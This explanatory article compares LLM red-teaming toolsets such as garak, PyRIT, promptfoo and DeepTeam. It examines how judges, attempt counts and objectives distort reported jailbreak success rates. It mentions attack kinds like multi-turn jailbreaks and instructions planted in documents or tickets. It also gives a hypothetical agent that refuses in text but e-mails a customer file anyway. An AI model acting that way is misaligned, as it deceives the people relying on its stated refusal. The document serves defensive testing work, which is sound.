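| PyRIT | 0.14.0, mid-2026 | Converters | 82 | Microsoft |
| promptfoo | June 2026 | Vulnerability types | 50+ | John-Mathews and Combessie |
| DeepTeam | January 2026 | Apparently attack methods | 19 | *OpenRT* |
| DeepTeam | June 2026 | Attack methods | 10+ | John-Mathews and Combessie |
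| DeepTeam | 1.0.9, mid-2026 | Attack methods | 27 | Confident AI |
| Dreadnode's toolkit | May 2026 | Transforms | 450 | Dheekonda and colleagues |
| Arcanum taxonomy | 1.6.1 | Entries, without software | 172 | Executive Offense |

Whether PyRIT looks larger or smaller than garak depends on the units compared. PyRIT's 82 converters outnumber garak's 33 categories, but its nine attack methods are far fewer than garak's 120 probes. Sources disagree even when they count the same unit in the same tool. Within a single year, three of them put DeepTeam's attack methods at more than ten, 19 and 27. New releases may explain part of the spread, but so may different decisions about what to count. A tester learns more by checking whether a catalogue has an entry they need, such as a test for instructions hidden in retrieved documents, than by comparing totals.

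### Four scanners in 2024

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, ran four tools against the same four models. The tools were garak, PyRIT, Giskard (from the company of that name) and Meta's CyberSecEval, which mainly tests models that write code. PyRIT was then at a development build of version 0.2.2, so the results are now history. They still show what happens when each tool brings its own prompts and its own judge. These are the success rates for jailbreaks:

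| Tool | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

A Giskard user would have concluded that Command R was far weaker than the other three. A CyberSecEval user would have seen little difference among the four models, and a PyRIT user would have worried mainly about Mistral Small. The table can't show which tool had the best attacks, because a high rate could come from strong attacks, easy objectives or a lenient judge.

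To check the judges, the team labelled 1,045 replies by hand. Every tool's judge made mistakes, and the highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was garak's, at 37%. Language models were more reliable judges than rules that matched words or patterns. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it counted a reply as a refusal even though the reply said the model would produce unethical content. Language models also made mistakes. One identified the harmful part of a reply that contained both a refusal and a full answer, but still classified the whole reply as a refusal. Brokman and colleagues left out replies that were hard to classify, so the judges probably did worse in ordinary use.

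They also found that Garak had the widest set of ready-made tests but was hard to customise, while PyRIT was very flexible but required a lot of prompt-writing and produced no formal report. Their main proposal was that a tool should count as covering a vulnerability only if its judge detects it accurately enough, which would shorten some catalogues considerably.

### Changing only the judge

Later experiments isolated the judge's effect by keeping the prompts and replies fixed. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 replies to garak's attacks from three models. They scored every reply with garak's own detectors, most of which are simple rules, and again with a language model. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in one. In that last category, a 10% success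 rate under one judge would be about 90% under the other.

The team then used another language model as the reference for deciding which judge was right. Measured against its decisions, replacing the judges raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, and the choice of judge could move a reported success rate by up to 33% in either direction. Some human labels supported the reference model's decisions, but most reference labels came from the model alone, so the 89% may partly reflect two language models making the same mistakes.

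Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 1,040 replies from two older open models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. By human labels, attacks succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% to Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama 3 looked safer when judged by a classifier from HarmBench (4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3), but Llama 2 looked safer when judged by OpenAI's moderation tool (3.5% and 7.7%).

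The HarmBench classifier missed many fake news stories and fake reviews, and the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Only one person labelled the replies, and the HarmBench gap was small enough that it could have been due to chance. But a reader who saw only one judge's figures could not have spotted these problems.

Even a single judge can produce different success rates, depending on the cutoff. One of the eight judges scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Wan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the judge's prompt, version and cutoff. They also want researchers to define harm. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, five developed their own definition and 23 gave none.

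### One attempt or ten

Two success rates can also differ because one attack had more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. That method drew 392 replies to each request and kept the most promising, while the rival drew one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and three years for the other.

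Giving both toolsets the same number of tries makes the comparison fairer, but the result can still depend on that number. Suppose two tools each attack ten objectives. Tool A succeeds in 90% of attempts on four of them and never on the other six, while Tool B succeeds in 20% of attempts on all ten. If attempts are independent, Tool A achieves more objectives on average with one try at each (3.6 against 2), but Tool B achieves more with ten tries at each (about 8.9 against 4).

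| Attempts per objective | Objectives tool A achieves, on average | Objectives tool B achieves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 (36%) | 10 × 0.2 = 2 (20%) |
| 10 | 4 × (1 − 0.1^10) ≈ 4 (40%) | 10 × (1 − 0.8^10) ≈ 8.9 (89%) |

Tool A has a higher success rate than tool B when each gets one attempt, but tool B's rate is much higher when each gets ten. The one-attempt result is the better guide if the application locks out a user after one suspicious message, and the ten-attempt result is better if an attacker can keep opening new chats. Comparing tool A's rate with one attempt (36%) to tool B's with ten (89%) would not help in either case. Reporting the rate at several numbers of attempts would let readers choose the result that fits their product.

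The target's settings also affect the outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 unaltered requests at 49 different settings for randomness. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. A tool that makes many attempts will therefore look stronger when its target runs at a high temperature than at a low one.

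Objectives can distort a comparison in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published set. For one request, an answer would clearly have broken the developer's policy. Seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A tool with many objectives like these will report a high success rate against almost any model, because few of them call for a refusal.

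### How judge errors shift a success rate

If a judge's error rates are known, a short formula from Chouldechova and colleagues gives the success rate it will report on average:

reported rate = (true rate × share of successes it catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts)

When Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge, five red-teamers labelled 600 replies. Of 354 replies that were not successful jailbreaks, the judge wrongly counted eight (2.3%). Of 246 that were, it missed 58 (23.6%). Putting these rates into the formula gives:

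| True success rate | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 90% | 69% |

The judge would make weak targets look stronger than they are and very strong targets look slightly weaker. At a true success rate of 1%, about three-quarters of the reported successes would be false alarms. A tester can also solve the formula for the true rate, which gives about 51% for a reported 40%, but this works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new replies.

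That condition often fails. The FAR.AI judge missed 11% of true jailbreaks in the cyber domain and 33% in biology, with no false alarms in the sample for either. If 60% of attacks succeeded in both domains, the measured rates would be about 53% for cyber and 40% for biology. Measured rates can also differ when the judge is equally accurate overall on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems succeed half the time and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. The measured success rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge is more likely to label the first system's replies as successes. The same could happen with two toolsets if one tends to produce garbled replies that the judge mistakes for compliance.

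Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives more serious. If a judge counts 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and its errors are independent, attacks on a target that never complies will still appear to succeed on about a fifth of objectives after ten attempts at each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against human labels and found that attacks relying on many attempts gained disproportionately from false positives. The judges it tested were on average only slightly better than a coin flip, whereas FAR.AI's judge agreed with people on 89% of replies. A good result for one judge in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another judge or setting.

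FAR.AI's check was careful, but it probably overstates the judge's accuracy a little. Two people labelled a fifth of the sample and agreed well. The team then had people relabel the 84 replies on which the judge and the original label differed, without showing them either verdict. Eighteen labels changed, all necessarily to match the judge's verdict, which lowered the share of missed jailbreaks from 28.5% to 23.6%. The team didn't re-examine replies on which the judge and the person had agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain. The sample also contained no true jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it can't be used to estimate how many the judge would miss on the most resistant models.

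### Newer hands-on tests

The more recent *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks*, from Orq, compares promptfoo and DeepTeam with Orq's own tool, Evaluatorq. It does not cover garak or PyRIT. Orq ran the tools against three models in three forms: a weakly protected agent, an agent with strict instructions, and the model alone. A panel of three language models then rescored every attack by vote.

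The tools' own judges reported between 0.86 and 2.47 times as many successes as the panel did. DeepTeam would have ranked first on its own judge's verdicts, but it ranked last on the panel's. Against the weakly protected agents, the success rates based on the panel's verdicts were 47.3% for Evaluatorq, 28.7% for promptfoo and 22.0% for DeepTeam. Against the agents with strict instructions, the rates fell to 14.9%, 8.4% and 4.6%, respectively.

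The choice of techniques could also reverse the ranking of the tools. In a broad run, promptfoo's success rate was 16.0% and DeepTeam's was 8.0%. When each tool used only its five strongest multi-turn techniques, promptfoo's rate fell to 13.9% and DeepTeam's rose to 15.8%. Someone comparing default settings might therefore reject a tool that would do better after a few minutes of configuration.

Orq acknowledges that the test wasn't fully controlled and names no clear winner. Each attack tool wrote its own attacks, and the model that generated them blocked many of DeepTeam's before they reached the target. The agents also had no working tools, so an attack could only produce text that looked like a tool call. In Orq's statistical analysis, the choice of attack tool explained 17% of the variation in results and the type of target explained 39%. The gap is partly due to the test's design, since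 Orq deliberately built one weak agent and one strong one.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) checks a single tool against a list of needs. The list comes from a guide to testing agents that the Alliance, an industry group, had written with OWASP's AI Exchange. PyRIT did well on multi-turn attacks, chained converters, scoring and record-keeping. Its main weakness was that it examines only what an agent writes. It can prompt an agent to misuse a tool and score the reply, but it can't observe whether the agent used the tool. By itself, PyRIT would therefore pass an assistant that declines a request in its reply but e-mails the customer file anyway. A programmer could fix this by connecting PyRIT to the application's logs. PyRIT also can't track changes in an agent's internal state or test several agents working together.

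The Cloud Security Alliance also gives PyRIT percentages, such as more than 95% for automating core red teaming and 40% for checking whole agent systems, but doesn't show how it calculated them. A test plan in the appendix includes success rates of 5% and 0% from two sets of 20 prompts. These may be sample figures, since they appear under a heading about expected output and the plan lists running the tests as a next step. Even if the results are real, the sets are too small to confirm the plan's hypothesis that a well-guarded model fails less than 5% of the time. If 20 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. The evaluation is most useful as a list of what PyRIT can and can't observe. It doesn't show whether other tools do better, because the Alliance didn't apply the same checks to any other tool.

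### What a fair comparison would need

*SkillSecurer* (2026), from a neighbouring field, is a good example of how to run such a comparison. It compares the researchers' own scanner with three others that look for malicious instructions hidden in skills, the packages of instructions that agents load for particular tasks. Every scanner received the same files, and those that used a language model all used the same one. The researchers routed the other scanners' model calls through a proxy that recorded the number of calls, the tokens and the cost. They counted a crashed scan as a missed detection, and checked whether an alert was about the planted instruction or something unrelated in the file.

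A comparison of attack toolsets could work in much the same way. The testers would keep one application unchanged, such as the shop's support assistant, fill it with invented customer records and reset it before each run. They would give every tool the same objectives, and software would check whether most of these were met by searching the replies for an invented phone number or the e-mail log for a forbidden call. If a tool cannot plant text in a support ticket, the report should list that route as untested rather than as an attack the application resisted.

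Each tool could use its own judge to steer an adaptive attack, but a common judge would produce the final scores, with the identity of the tool that sent each prompt hidden. People would check every reported success for false positives and a random sample of the reported failures to look for successful attacks the judge missed.

Each tool should get the same amount of money rather than the same number of attempts, because one attempt may be a single prompt or a conversation that takes fifty model calls. The money would cover the target, the attacker model and any judge that guides the attack. The testers would record set-up time separately. They would run each tool both with its default settings and with settings its developers chose in advance, because Orq's results changed so much with the choice of techniques.

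The testers would then have to decide what counts as winning. Suppose two tools each spend $500, and a reviewer costs $2 for every reported success:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported successes | 100 | 40 |
| Total cost, including review | $700 | $580 |
| Confirmed successes | 60 | 36 |
| Cost per confirmed success | $11.67 | $16.11 |
| Distinct failures | 6 | 12 |
| Cost per distinct failure | $116.67 | $48.33 |

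Tool A costs less per confirmed success, but many of its successes exploit the same weakness. Tool B is better value for a team that wants to know what to repair. One practical way to count distinct failures is to count two successes as one failure if a single repair would stop both. FAR.AI's effective sample size would be hard to use here, because it measures shared components and each tool divides its attacks into components differently.

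A single run could mislead, so the testers would repeat the comparison perhaps five times and resend each successful attack to see how often it works. If tool B finds 12 distinct failures in every run but only four of them appear in all the runs, a team would need several runs to find most of the failures the tool can find. The testers would also need to compare the tools on a second application, because a tool that does well on a shop assistant may do badly on a coding agent.

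### The case for comparing features

A test like this could take weeks, and a new release could soon put its results out of date. A feature comparison is quicker and can rule out tools that a team couldn't use, however good their attacks. John-Mathews and Combessie, who work at Giskard, add that AI applications have no equivalent of the databases of known flaws that buyers use to measure conventional scanners. A tool might find 200 problems in a demonstration chatbot and miss the one that matters in the buyer's own product.

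One ranking compares tools by whether they check quality as well as security, can test agents, help with repairs, and can be adapted to a team's own business. These are sensible criteria, but Giskard, which ranks first, says it built its product around them.

Which toolset is best depends on the team. Brokman and colleagues thought that a large company with many uses for language models would want garak's ready-made tests, and that a firm with one product would do better with a toolset it could customise. Customising takes skill, though, and the Cloud Security Alliance found PyRIT hard for beginners. A team may find more vulnerabilities with a less powerful tool it runs every week than with a powerful one that only one employee understands.

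Reporting and automation matter for similar reasons. In its own comparison with garak, Promptfoo emphasises that developers can run a small set of tests on every proposed code change and a full scan each night. Promptfoo also matches results to OWASP's categories and the EU's AI Act, and Confident AI advertises that DeepTeam does something similar for several standards. These features don't make attacks stronger, but automatic tests can catch a weakness that returns after an update, and a report in a familiar format is easier to pass to whoever has to approve the repair.

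Buyers also need to know who will maintain the tool. OpenAI bought Promptfoo in March 2026, according to Cankurt, and the core remains free and open source. John-Mathews and Combessie question whether a tool owned by a model developer can stay neutral. Their concern is fair, though they are an interested party. They also date the purchase to 2025, so buyers should check even simple facts in such comparisons. A team can check the features that matter most by connecting the tool to its application and seeing whether it finds a known weakness.
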